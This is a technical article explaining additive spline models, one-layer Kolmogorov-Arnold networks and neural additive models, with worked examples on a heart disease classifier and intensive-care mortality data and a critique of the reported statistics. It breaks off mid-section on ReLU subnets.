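# Reading a neural network's logits feature by feature: additive spline models and their limits

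## Logits, splines and additive models

An additive spline model is a classifier or regression model whose score is a constant plus a sum of curves, one for each input feature. Statisticians have worked with such models since the early 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have more recently built neural networks of the same form. A reader can plot the curves, see how much each feature adds to the score for a given patient or house, and check the total by hand. An ordinary neural network's score can't be read this way, because its layers mix the features together before producing it.

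### The score behind a probability

Consider a classifier with two classes, say patients who survive five years after an operation and patients who do not. Before it gives a probability $p$ of survival, it computes an unbounded score $F$, the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

$$F = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ on the right is the sigmoid, which turns the logit back into a probability. A logit of 0 means even odds.

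The same increase in a logit can raise the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. Going from a logit of 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.731, a gain of 23 percentage points. Going from 4 to 5 raises it from 0.982 to 0.993, a gain of about one point. Both steps multiply the odds by the same factor, $e$, or about 2.72. So a curve on the logit scale shows a feature's effect on the odds, but the effect on the probability also depends on the rest of the score.

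With more than two classes the model computes one logit per class, and the softmax function converts them together:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{F_k}}{e^{F_1} + \dots + e^{F_K}}.$$

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For two classes, it reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. With three or more classes, every probability depends on every logit, which makes a single class's curves much harder to read.

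### A sum of curves

An additive model computes its score as

$$F(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

Here $b$ is the intercept, each $f_j$ is a shape function of one feature, and its value $f_j(x_j)$ for a particular input is that feature's contribution. The simplest case is linear logistic regression, in which every shape function is a straight line, $f_j(x_j) = \beta_j x_j$, so one more year of age adds the same amount to the logit at 30 as at 80. The general model still sums the contributions, but its shape functions need not be straight lines.

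Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, give two reasons for modelling the logit, rather than the probability, as a sum of curves. A sum of curves for the probability could fall below 0 or rise above 1, whereas a logit may take any value. The logit also separates the base rate from everything else. If the odds of a disease are twice as high in one population as in another, and the disease is otherwise alike in both, then $b$ is higher by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the curves stay the same. This suits medicine, where doctors often know the overall risk and want to learn what modifies it.

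Hastie and Tibshirani's example was a study of 306 patients who had undergone breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital. The label was survival for five years, and the features were the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of positive axillary nodes (lymph nodes in the armpit containing cancer). They measured fit by the deviance, which is lower for a better fit. A constant alone had a deviance of 353.67. Fitting a straight line to each feature reduced it to 328.75, and fitting a smooth curve to each reduced it to 308.22, with about four more parameters. Smooth curves for age and year alone gave 346.71, so most of the improvement over the constant came from the node curve.

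They then compared the curves with a formula that other statisticians had found for the same data, which had a cubic polynomial in age, a straight line in year, and the logarithm of one plus the number of nodes. The shapes were very similar. Much of the later work rests on the hope of fitting a free curve first and then recognizing a closed form in it. But the formula also had a term that multiplies age by year of operation, which no sum of one-feature curves can represent, and it reached a deviance of 302.30 with only seven parameters.

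### How a spline stores a curve

Computers usually represent a free-form curve as a spline, a function made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. In a cubic spline, each piece has degree three, and the two pieces that meet at an ordinary knot have the same value, slope and second derivative there, so the curve looks smooth.

Storing the pieces separately would be awkward, since a change to one of them would break the joins. Programs therefore write the spline as a weighted sum of ready-made bumps, the B-spline basis:

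$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i B_{i,k}(x).$$

The bumps depend only on the knots $t_0 < t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ and on the degree $k$, and fitting the curve means choosing the coefficients $c_i$. A recursion builds the bumps, beginning with steps. $B_{i,0}(x)$ equals 1 when $x$ lies between $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$ and 0 elsewhere, and each higher degree blends two neighbors from the degree below:

$$B_{i,k}(x) = \frac{x - t_i}{t_{i+k} - t_i}\,B_{i,k-1}(x) + \frac{t_{i+k+1} - x}{t_{i+k+1} - t_{i+1}}\,B_{i+1,k-1}(x).$$

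Degree 1 gives tents, and degree 3 gives smooth bumps, each four intervals wide.

Suppose the feature is age in decades, with knots at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we want the value of a cubic spline at age 35, or $x = 3.5$. At degree 0 only the step from 3 to 4 is nonzero. The recursion then spreads it out:

| Degree | Nonzero basis values at $x = 3.5$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 |
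| 3 | 0.0208, 0.4792, 0.4792, 0.0208 |

The 0.75 in the third row, for instance, is $\frac{3.5-2}{2}\times 0.5 + \frac{5-3.5}{2}\times 0.5$. Each row sums to 1. Now let the coefficients of the four cubic bumps be −0.8, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. The contribution of age is

$$f(3.5) = 0.0208(-0.8) + 0.4792(-0.2) + 0.4792(0.7) + 0.0208(1.0) \approx 0.244,$$

which multiplies the odds by about 1.28. Multiplying out the same four bumps gives the polynomial for everyone between 30 and 40. With $u = x - 3$ it is $-0.15 + 0.75u + 0.15u^2 - 0.15u^3$, and at $u = 0.5$ it returns 0.244 again. A spline is thus already a formula, if a long one: one short polynomial per interval.

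Only four coefficients determine the curve's value at any one point, however many knots it has. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) uses this to fit its splines quickly. It also matters when reading the plot, because a few unusual patients aged 90 cannot directly bend the curve at age 35, whereas they could if a single polynomial covered the whole range.

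The modeler still has to choose how wiggly the curve may be. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, describe two ways to do this. A regression spline has a modest number of knots at chosen places. A smoothing spline has a knot at every distinct data value and is fitted with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the square of its second derivative. At $\lambda = 0$ it runs through the data points, and as $\lambda$ approaches infinity it becomes a straight line. Buja and colleagues preferred the smoothing spline because adding or moving a regression spline's knots changes its smoothness in jumps. Cheon and colleagues combine the two, using a fixed set of knots and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighboring coefficients. In all these versions, a bump in a plotted curve may come from the data or from a penalty that was too weak, and readers can't tell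 which from the plot alone.

### Moving constants between curves

Adding 0.5 to $f_1$ everywhere and subtracting 0.5 from $f_2$ everywhere leaves every prediction unchanged. The height of a single curve is therefore not meaningful by itself, but differences in height between points on the same curve are.

The standard remedy is centering. For each shape function, take its average over the training data, subtract that average from the curve, and add it to the intercept:

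$$\tilde f_j(x_j) = f_j(x_j) - \bar f_j, \qquad \tilde b = b + \sum_j \bar f_j.$$

If $b$ is −2.0 and two curves average 0.3 and −0.1, moving those averages into the intercept changes it to −1.8 and makes both curves average zero. A contribution of 0.244 is then 0.244 above the feature's average contribution. The intercept becomes the average logit over the data, which generally differs from the logit of the average probability.

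Centering the curves in this way settles their constants, but when features depend on one another, parts of a curve can still move from one feature to another with little or no change in the predictions. The Python package *dnamite* (Van Ness and Udell, 2025), which fits additive models whose shape functions are small neural networks, centers the curves after training. The paper states that this makes them identifiable, which is too strong as a general claim.

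### Fitting one curve at a time

Buja and colleagues credit the additive model to Friedman and Stuetzle's *Projection Pursuit Regression* (1980). This is perhaps a little generous, since Friedman and Stuetzle already wrote of "standard additive models". Their method summed smooth functions of weighted combinations of features, and the additive model was the restricted case in which each function takes a single feature.

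Statisticians used one-variable functions because they had too little data to estimate functions of many variables directly. One can estimate a score at a point by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases, but with many features, few cases are nearby. Friedman and Stuetzle give the example of data spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, where a neighborhood containing a tenth of the data has to cover about 80% of each feature's range. With a single feature, it would cover only 10%.

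Their paper also has the name backfitting, for readjusting earlier curves once a new one has joined the sum. In the form Hastie and Tibshirani give for a numerical outcome $y$, it goes as follows:

1. Set the constant to the average of $y$ and all curves to zero.
2. Pick a feature and subtract from $y$ the constant and all the other curves.
3. Smooth what is left against that feature. The result is the feature's new curve.
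4. Go round the features until the squared error stops falling.

Buja and colleagues showed that this is the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves a system of linear equations by updating one block of unknowns at a time. They also proved that it always converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic smoothing splines.

A classifier needs one more step, because subtracting logits from a label of 0 or 1 makes no sense. Hastie and Tibshirani replace the label with a working value on the logit scale,

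$$z = F + \frac{y - p}{p(1-p)},$$

where $F$ and $p$ are the current logit and probability. A survivor to whom the model currently gives even odds has $z = 0 + 0.5/0.25 = 2$. Backfitting to these values, with weights $p(1-p)$, gives new curves and so new working values, and the procedure repeats until the deviance stops falling. Neural versions mostly skip all this and train every curve at once by gradient descent. The fitted object is of the same kind.

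### A one-layer Kolmogorov-Arnold network

In an ordinary neural network each connection multiplies its input by a number, and each node applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, moved the nonlinearity onto the connections. In their Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, every connection has its own learned function of one variable, and the nodes only add. Each of these functions is a fixed smooth term plus a spline, with a trainable weight on each:

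$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x).$$

The fixed term is known as SiLU. The spline part starts close to zero, and training shapes it from there.

Now take a KAN with one layer, running from $d$ features straight to one output. The output node adds what arrives:

$$F(x) = \phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2) + \dots + \phi_d(x_d).$$

A one-layer KAN is an additive model. Centering each $\phi_j$ and collecting the averages into $b$ puts it in the standard form. Conversely, an additive model with spline shape functions is a one-layer KAN with every $w_b$ set to zero. Its intercept can be absorbed into any one of the splines, because the basis values sum to 1 between the end knots. The SiLU term also depends on only one feature, so including it keeps the model additive. Past the outermost knots, all the basis functions are zero and only the SiLU term remains, so the curve there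 reflects the choice of SiLU more than any data.

Researchers in different fields have pointed this out. *KAPLAN* (Boulitsakis Logothetis, Wood and Liò, 2026) derives it for survival analysis, where the sum gives the logarithm of a patient's hazard. *Multivariate quantile regression via Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) makes the same point by treating a small generalized additive model as the core element from which a KAN is built. In pure mathematics, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025) uses the smallest case, a KAN with one input and one output. This is essentially a single cubic spline whose value is the logit and passes through a sigmoid.

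With several classes, the layer has one output per class. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses a matrix form in which all outputs share each feature's basis values, but each output has its own weights. Ten features and three classes therefore give thirty curves. A second layer would pass the sums of these curves through further curves, so the network would generally no longer be additive.

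### What an exact curve leaves open

For models that are not additive, analysts usually rely on tools applied after training. Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025) criticize these tools as external to the model in *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks*. SHAP (Shapley value attribution) splits one prediction among the features by adding them one at a time and averaging the change each makes over all possible orders. For the logit of an additive model, SHAP returns exactly the centered contributions if absent features are averaged over the data independently of those present. Partial dependence sets one feature to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this over a range of values traces a curve, which for the logit of an additive model is the feature's shape function plus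 a constant.

So an additive model needs neither tool. As Van Ness and Udell note, a plot of its shape function already gives the feature's exact contribution to the score before the sigmoid. The plot describes the model exactly, but a reader usually wants to know more than that. Hastie and Tibshirani warned in 1986 that when features depend on one another, different sets of curves can add up to the same fitted surface, so a feature's curve may not be unique. The curve also need not be causal. In the breast cancer data, the node curve gives the difference in log-odds between a patient with ten positive nodes and a patient with none, other features equal, but it does not estimate the effect of removing nodes. The curves may also be incomplete, as the rival formula suggests, because a sum of three single-feature curves cannot include its product of age and year.

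## A heart disease classifier written as one formula

Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained a one-layer KAN to identify people who have had heart disease or a heart attack, then replaced its splines with elementary functions such as sines. The result is a closed-form logit with eight features that anyone can compute on a pocket calculator. The data come from a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention health survey in which 9.4% of respondents had the condition. Because the label records respondents' medical history, the model detects disease rather than forecasting it.

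### One curve for each feature and class

The paper calls this one-layer network the Kolmogorov-Arnold Additive Model, or KAAM. Each class $p$ has a logit $F^p$, which is the sum of an intercept $b^p$ and a spline $f^p_j$ for each feature $j$. With two classes, only the difference $F^1 - F^0$ affects the probability, so feature $j$ contributes $f^1_j(x_j) - f^0_j(x_j)$ to the log-odds. Anything added to both curves cancels, so either curve is not very informative on its own.

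A companion model, Logistic-KAN, can pass the sums through one or two more layers of splines before the sigmoid. This lets it represent interactions between features, but its formulas are then nested.

Almodóvar and colleagues collect the contributions in what they call a logit matrix. It has a row for each patient, a column for each feature and a last column for the intercept:

$$\Delta_{ij} = f^1_j(x_{ij}) - f^0_j(x_{ij}), \qquad \Delta_{i,d+1} = b^1 - b^0.$$

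The contributions in a patient's row add up to that patient's logit. Averaging each column gives an "average patient". Replacing one of these averages with a real patient's contribution shows how much that feature changes the average patient's probability. The distance between two rows measures how similar two patients are to the model, which can differ a lot from how similar their records look. The entries are exact because no term involves two features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a model with pairwise terms needs an outside rule to divide each pair's effect between its two features.

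### Replacing a spline with a symbol

To shorten a spline, the KAN software that Liu and colleagues released goes through a list of elementary functions: powers, exponentials, sines, hyperbolic tangents and so on. For each candidate $g$ it looks for four numbers that make

$$c\,g(ax + b) + d$$

follow the learned curve as closely as possible. It searches a grid of values for $a$ and $b$, and finds $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. The score for each candidate is

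$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the spline's value at a data point, $\hat y_i$ is the candidate's value there and $\bar y$ is the spline's average. A perfect match scores 1. The user can choose among the candidates or leave the choice to a function called auto_symbolic, as the researchers behind *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* did with their single spline. *Construction of a diagnostic model for temporal lobe epilepsy*, which applies a KAN to gene data, plots each fitted formula with its $R^2$, so a reader can see how much the replacement lost.

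Replacing a binary feature's curve with a straight line loses nothing, because only the curve's values at 0 and 1 matter and a straight line can pass through any two points. Five of the eight features in the heart formula are binary, so only age, general health and physical health needed a nonlinear function.

A feature with a handful of values can cause trouble, because nothing constrains the symbol between them. One logit in the same paper's three-class diabetes model contains the term

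$$0.493\cos(5.816 \times \text{insulin} + 5.997),$$

where insulin is a code from 0 to 3. At the four codes the term equals 0.47, 0.36, 0.17 and −0.06, a gentle decline. At 0.5, which is not a code, it equals −0.43. The much slower wave $0.493\cos(0.467 \times \text{insulin} + 0.286)$ takes the same values at all four codes, because 5.816 and 0.467 add up to $2\pi$. Someone reading the printed term would see a rapid oscillation for which the data give no evidence at all.

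### Two patients, term by term

The September 2025 version of the paper gives this logit for heart disease:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F = {} & 0.52\,\text{DiffWalk} + 0.49\,\text{HighChol} + 1.4\,\text{Sex} + 0.21\,\text{Smoker} + 0.82\,\text{Stroke} \\
& + 1.15\sin(0.79\,\text{Age} + 0.6) - 1.09\sin(0.8\,\text{Age} - 2.59) \\
& + 0.13\cos(1.43\,\text{PhysHlth} + 3.55) \\
& + 1.18\tanh(0.63\,\text{GenHlth} + 0.91) + 0.76\tanh(0.7\,\text{GenHlth} + 0.86) - 4.28.
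\end{aligned}
$$

The first five features are 0 or 1. DiffWalk means difficulty walking, and Sex is 1 for men. The other three are measured in standard deviations from the mean. GenHlth is the respondent's rating of their own health, where higher numbers mean worse health, and PhysHlth is the number of recent days of poor physical health.

Almodóvar and colleagues examine two people from the test set, neither of whom had heart disease. Both have high cholesterol, a GenHlth of 0.457 and a PhysHlth of −0.487. Neither has had a stroke or has difficulty walking. Patient A is a woman of almost exactly average age (−0.011) who does not smoke. Patient B is a man who smokes and is 0.972 standard deviations older than average.

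Age takes the most arithmetic. For Patient B the first sine is $\sin(0.79 \times 0.972 + 0.6) = \sin(1.368) = 0.979$, which contributes $1.15 \times 0.979 = 1.13$. The second is $\sin(0.8 \times 0.972 - 2.59) = \sin(-1.812) = -0.971$, and with its coefficient of −1.09 it contributes 1.06. Together they come to 2.18. The remaining terms go the same way:

| Term | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
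| High cholesterol | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Sex | 0 | 1.40 |
| Smoker | 0 | 0.21 |
| Stroke, difficulty walking | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| General health | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Physical health | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Intercept | −4.28 | −4.28 |
| **Logit** | **−1.10** | **1.49** |
| **Probability** | **0.25** | **0.82** |

The paper's table lists 0.250 and 0.813. A probability of 0.813 corresponds to a logit of 1.47, and rounding the coefficients to two decimals easily accounts for the 0.02 difference.

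The two logits differ by 2.59, so Patient B's predicted odds of heart disease are about 13 times Patient A's. Sex accounts for 1.40 of the difference, age for 0.98 and smoking for 0.21. Almodóvar and colleagues attribute Patient B's higher risk to sex and smoking, and describe both patients as having high-risk ages. But sex and age seem to explain the difference better, since age contributes almost five times as much to it as smoking does.

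These contributions are not centered, so the 1.61 for general health isn't necessarily Patient A's biggest problem. The general-health curve is above 1 even for people of average health, and the large negative intercept offsets it.

An explicit formula also lets readers catch mistakes. The November revision gives the physical-health term as $0.13\cos(1.43\,\text{PhysHlth} - 7.44)$, where the cosine is almost certainly a misprint for a sine. Most coefficients changed by only 0.01 or 0.02 from the September version, but the cosine makes this term's curve quite different. It also gives Patient A a probability of 0.260, whereas Almodóvar and colleagues now report 0.244. A sine gives 0.244 and nearly the same curve as in September. In their table of similar patients, the predicted risk rises from 0.291 to 0.320 between two otherwise identical people as PhysHlth goes from −0.487 to 2.955, whereas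 with the printed cosine it would fall.

### Two sines that are really one

It is odd for a formula to have two sines of age with nearly the same frequency. They probably come from the model's two outputs, one sine for each class, with the second subtracted from the first. Since $-\sin(\theta) = \sin(\theta + \pi)$, the second term equals $1.09\sin(0.8\,\text{Age} + 0.552)$, which is almost in step with the first. Averaging the frequencies and phases, weighted by the amplitudes, gives

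$$f_{\text{age}} \approx 2.24\sin(0.795\,\text{Age} + 0.576).$$

The two hyperbolic tangents merge in the same way, into about $1.94\tanh(0.657\,\text{GenHlth} + 0.89)$.

The merged sine is much easier to read than the original pair. It peaks where $0.795\,\text{Age} + 0.576 = \pi/2$, about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean age, and then falls, though little of the fall lies within the data. The survey's age groups are about 0.33 standard deviations apart. Patient B's two oldest neighbors in the paper's table have a standardized age of 1.299, where the contribution is 2.24. In the next group up, at about 1.63, it is 2.14, so the model gives that group odds about 9% lower. The drop may reflect something real about very old respondents, a few unusual people in a small sample, or just the fact that a sine has to fall after its peak.

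Outside the range of the data, the age term depends heavily on which function was chosen to represent it. A saturating curve, $2.5\tanh(0.72\,\text{Age} + 0.52)$, fits the merged sine with an $R^2$ of 0.998 at half-unit steps from −2 to 1.5, and is never more than 0.11 away from it at those points. But at three standard deviations above the mean, the sine gives 0.40 and the hyperbolic tangent gives 2.48, so the odds differ by a factor of about eight. At four standard deviations the sine gives −1.29, a lower contribution than for respondents well below average age. No survey respondent is that old, but someone who entered age in years instead of standard deviations would get an arbitrary point on the sine wave, with no warning.

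So the sine is not evidence of a periodic process in the heart. The learned curve rises, most steeply a little below the average age, and then flattens. Several families of functions can do that over a limited range. To recognize a law in the formula, a scientist would need another reason to prefer one family, such as a theory of the disease or data from much older people. Mathematicians have met the same difficulty with far cleaner data. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* reports a simple decision function, built on one average, that worked for problem sizes from 6 to 14, but leaves open why that average should separate the classes.

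### Rounding the coefficients

Almodóvar and colleagues compared three versions of the model on the same task: the original splines, the formula, and the formula with rounded coefficients. The table gives the September figures, with November's in parentheses. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.

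| Measure | Splines | Formula | Rounded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 (0.824) | 0.83 (0.825) | 0.86 (0.851) |
| AUC | 0.91 (0.914) | 0.91 (0.911) | 0.91 (0.913) |
| Precision | 0.37 (0.363) | 0.37 (0.366) | 0.42 (0.407) |
| Recall | 0.90 (0.907) | 0.90 (0.902) | 0.95 (0.906) |

Replacing the splines with a formula changes the results very little, which is good evidence that the formula closely matches the splines in the range where there is patient data. Rounding should matter least, but it changes accuracy by about three points. The paper suggests that rounding may act as a mild regularizer, removing detail the model had fitted to noise.

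The gain in accuracy may instead come from a shift in the cutoff. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy depends on which side of 0.5 each probability falls. Subtracting 0.1 from every logit leaves the AUC unchanged but moves patients just above the threshold below it. A change in accuracy without a change in AUC therefore suggests that the model ranks patients about as well as before, with the cutoff in a slightly different place. Moving the threshold for the original splines could produce the same gain.

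The November figures fit this account well. The test set has 200 patients, and the recalls in the paper's tables imply that 21 of them had the disease. The formula found 19 of the 21 both before and after rounding, while false alarms fell from about 33 to about 28. A small downward shift in the logits would have this effect. The September figures do not fit, because recall and precision rose together, and a uniform shift that catches one more sick patient can't also remove false alarms. Either rounding changed the order of a few patients, or something besides the rounding differed between the two runs.

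The paper describes rounding to three decimal places, but the printed formula has two. With three decimals, even if all the rounding errors had the same sign, the logit would shift by only about 0.013 for patients in the plotted range, which changes a predicted probability near 0.5 by about a third of a percentage point. Five of the 200 patients would have to be that close to the threshold for their predictions to change. With two decimals, the maximum shift is ten times as large, and five changed predictions would not be surprising.

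In November, Almodóvar and colleagues added confidence intervals to this comparison, such as 0.823 to 0.826 for the splines' accuracy. These are far too narrow for 200 patients. In the same paper's main results, the interval for KAAM's accuracy runs from 0.77 to 0.87, which is much wider than a three-point difference.

### Probabilities that are too high

Only about 36% of the patients to whom the model gave a probability above 0.5 had heart disease. If the probabilities were accurate, more than half would have had it. So Patient B's 0.81 doesn't mean an 81% chance of having the disease.

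Class balancing is the likely cause. Modelers often give members of a rare class more weight in training to keep the class from having too little influence on the model, and the search for KAAM's settings included this option. Giving the two classes equal total weight would multiply the weight of each sick patient by $0.906/0.094 \approx 9.6$ relative to a healthy one, which would raise the logit by about $\log 9.6 = 2.26$. Like any change in the base rate, this would mostly change the intercept. If KAAM did use such weights, subtracting 2.26 from the logits gives Patient A a probability of about 0.03 and Patient B one of about 0.32.

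The outcomes of the five training patients closest to Patient B fit the corrected figure better. The model predicted a risk above 0.81 for all five, but only one had the disease. Almodóvar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model overestimates risk in that region, and suggest that a doctor could use the neighbors to question the prediction. That is sensible, but the model's low precision suggests that it overestimates risk for high-risk patients generally. Correcting the intercept, which is one number in the formula, would improve the predictions for all of them.

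### How strong the comparison is

The paper argues that doctors can read KAAM without the model being less accurate. These are the paper's results on the heart data, with 95% intervals for the AUC. F1 combines precision and recall and is zero when a model finds no sick patients.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.90 | 0.38 (0.25–0.52) | 0.00 |
| Neural additive model | 0.90 | 0.38 (0.26–0.49) | 0.00 |
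| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.89 (0.83–0.95) | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.83–0.95) | 0.54 |
| Logistic-KAN | 0.84 | 0.91 (0.84–0.96) | 0.56 |
| KAAM | 0.82 | 0.90 (0.84–0.95) | 0.49 |

Both neural baselines predicted that everyone was healthy, which is enough for an accuracy of 0.90 when nine people in ten are healthy. The search included class balancing for the other four models but not for these two. That could explain an F1 of zero, but not an AUC of 0.38, which is below chance, on data where logistic regression reaches 0.89, so something went wrong in training those networks. The neural additive model also scored an F1 of 0.00 on an obesity dataset with nearly equal classes, despite an AUC of 0.89 there. Beating these two baselines is therefore no achievement, and their scores are weak evidence of what such networks can do.

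A neural additive model learns a separate curve for each feature, so plotting those curves might have shown what had happened. *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) gives an example from biology in which the summary score showed only that a KAN had failed on a rare class, while the KAN's steadily rising curve for one feature revealed why.

Logistic regression is the most important comparison because doctors already use it and it is at least as easy to read. KAAM's AUC is 0.01 higher and its F1 is 0.05 higher, but the intervals overlap almost entirely, so these data don't show that the curves are better than straight lines. Logistic-KAN's extra 0.01 of AUC doesn't show that interactions matter here either, though 21 sick patients are too few to rule that out.

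Almodóvar and colleagues rank the models on five measures across six datasets and average the reciprocals of each model's ranks, so a model that always came first would score 1. Logistic-KAN scores 0.76, KAAM 0.69, the random forest 0.64 and logistic regression 0.58. In the November text they call the improvements statistically robust, but their tests show no significant difference between the KAN models and either logistic regression or the random forest on any single measure. With all measures pooled, the adjusted p-values are 0.068 and 0.109. Only the ordinary neural network is clearly worse than the KAN models.

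More data would have settled much of this. The paper uses 1,000 of the survey's 253,680 respondents to imitate a realistic clinical study. That is a fair reason to train on a small sample but not to test on one. Scoring the finished formula on the other 252,680 people would take seconds and cut the standard error of its accuracy from about 2.7 percentage points to less than 0.1.

### Ranking features by variance

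Almodóvar and colleagues rank the features by the variance of each feature's column in the logit matrix. A feature that adds nearly the same amount for every patient does little to tell them apart, so it gets a low score. In the November chart the order is age, sex, general health, high cholesterol, difficulty walking, stroke, smoking and physical health.

The score depends on both the size of a feature's effect and how common the feature is. For a binary feature with coefficient $\beta$ that a share $q$ of patients have, it equals $\beta^2 q(1-q)$. If 4% of patients have had a stroke and half have high cholesterol, stroke scores $0.82^2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 = 0.026$ and cholesterol scores $0.49^2 \times 0.25 = 0.060$. Cholesterol ranks higher, although a stroke raises a patient's logit by much more. The ranking measures how much each feature matters across the population, so a doctor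 treating a stroke patient should look at the coefficient instead.

The scale of the features affects the variance-based scores less here than the paper's warning about it suggests, because the scores use the variance of the contributions, which are all on the logit scale. Writing age in months instead of years would stretch the curve horizontally without changing anyone's contribution. Scale can still affect training, for example through the placement of knots.

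Almodóvar and colleagues also computed SHAP values for the trained model and take the very similar ranking they found as validation. But for an additive logit, SHAP values are normally just the centered contributions. The variance used in the first ranking is the mean square of these contributions, and SHAP charts usually show their mean absolute value. Both rankings summarize the same numbers, so their agreement mainly confirms that the code works.

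Variance and mean absolute value can rank features differently simply because squaring gives more weight to large contributions in a few people. With stroke patients still making up 4% of the sample and smokers half, variance ranks stroke (0.026) above smoking (0.011), while mean absolute value ranks smoking (0.105) above stroke (0.063).

The paper also reports that the ranking is nearly the same for training and test patients, and in the diabetes example it presents this as evidence that the model generalizes. But both rankings use the same curves, so the match shows only that the two groups contain similar mixes of people. Retraining on another thousand respondents would test generalization, because the curves could then change.

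## Neural additive models: one small network per feature, rewritten as a spline

A shape function can be stored as a spline or as a small neural network. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature its own network, with one input and one output, and adds the outputs to an intercept to get the logit. This is the neural additive model (NAM) that failed as a baseline on the heart data, though it usually does much better. Its small networks are also splines, though some of them may have a great many pieces.

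Agarwal and colleagues compare their model with the generalized additive neural networks that William Potts published in 1999. In Potts's method, each feature's network began with a single hidden unit, and a person studied residual plots to decide where to add or remove units. This was so laborious that the networks had only one to five hidden units per feature. A NAM has hundreds or thousands per feature, and gradient descent trains all its networks together.

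### Networks that can learn jumps

Most of the hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Agarwal and colleagues tried two designs for each feature's network, which they call a subnet. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLUs. The other has a single hidden layer of 1,024 units of a kind they invented because ordinary ReLU networks had trouble learning jumps.

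An experiment on synthetic data showed the problem. It used 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, each with a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and drew 100 labels at each point. The log-odds therefore jumped up and down from one point to the next, and the test was whether a network could memorize them. After 10,000 passes over the data, a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units had learned only a fairly smooth curve, and so had one with three hidden layers, although both were large enough to represent the jumps. Training on small random batches caused the failure, which disappeared when every step used all the data.

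The new unit, called ExU for "exp-centered", computes

$$h(x) = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\, e^{w}(x - b))\bigr).$$

The unit's slope is $e^w$, so a small change in $w$ changes the slope a lot. Agarwal and colleagues start $w$ at around 3 to 4, which gives slopes of roughly 20 to 55. With $w = 3.5$, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases by 0.03, and it is flat on either side. A network of these units fitted the jumpy data far better.

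It can also fit noise far better, so training needs strong restraints. The loss that Agarwal and colleagues minimize is

$$\text{average of}\left[\ell(x, y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_k)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\gamma,$$

where $\ell$ measures the prediction error, $K$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ grows with the size of the weights. The middle term keeps each contribution close to zero unless the data pull it away. Training also switches off hidden units at random, which smooths the curves, and sometimes whole subnets, which encourages correlated features to share an effect.

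Agarwal and colleagues train 20 NAMs on different random splits of the training data and average their predictions. The average of several additive models is also additive, and its curve for each feature is the average of their curves for that feature. Plotting the separate curves as thin, overlaid lines shows where the models agree.

### Deaths in intensive care

One of the paper's case studies predicts which intensive-care patients will die, using 17 features from the MIMIC-II hospital database. The NAM had an AUC of 0.830, against 0.791 for logistic regression and 0.835 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model whose curves are sums of many small decision trees. The paper defines AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve. But its logistic regression scores 0.975 on a separate fraud dataset where one transaction in 580 is fraudulent, which looks more like the usual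 AUC, the area under the ROC curve.

Most of the curves fit what doctors know. Risk rises fastest after age 80 and is lowest for heart rates between 60 and 80. The strangest feature is a sudden drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332, a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Most patients had never had the test, and someone had filled in the missing values with the mean, 332. Doctors tend to skip the test when a patient's breathing seems normal, so the patients at exactly 332 were at low risk. A smooth curve would probably have blurred or missed this drop.

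Other jumps are harder to judge. Risk falls slightly when systolic blood pressure passes 175, 200 and 225, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that doctors begin stronger treatments at those round numbers. They cannot explain a dip near a bilirubin level of 35. Accuracy doesn't show which jumps are real, because NAMs with ordinary ReLUs learned much smoother curves on the same data and had nearly the same AUC, about 0.829. The drop at 332 is convincing because the missing measurements are separate evidence for it.

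### From hidden units to knots

A subnet with one hidden layer of ReLUs computes

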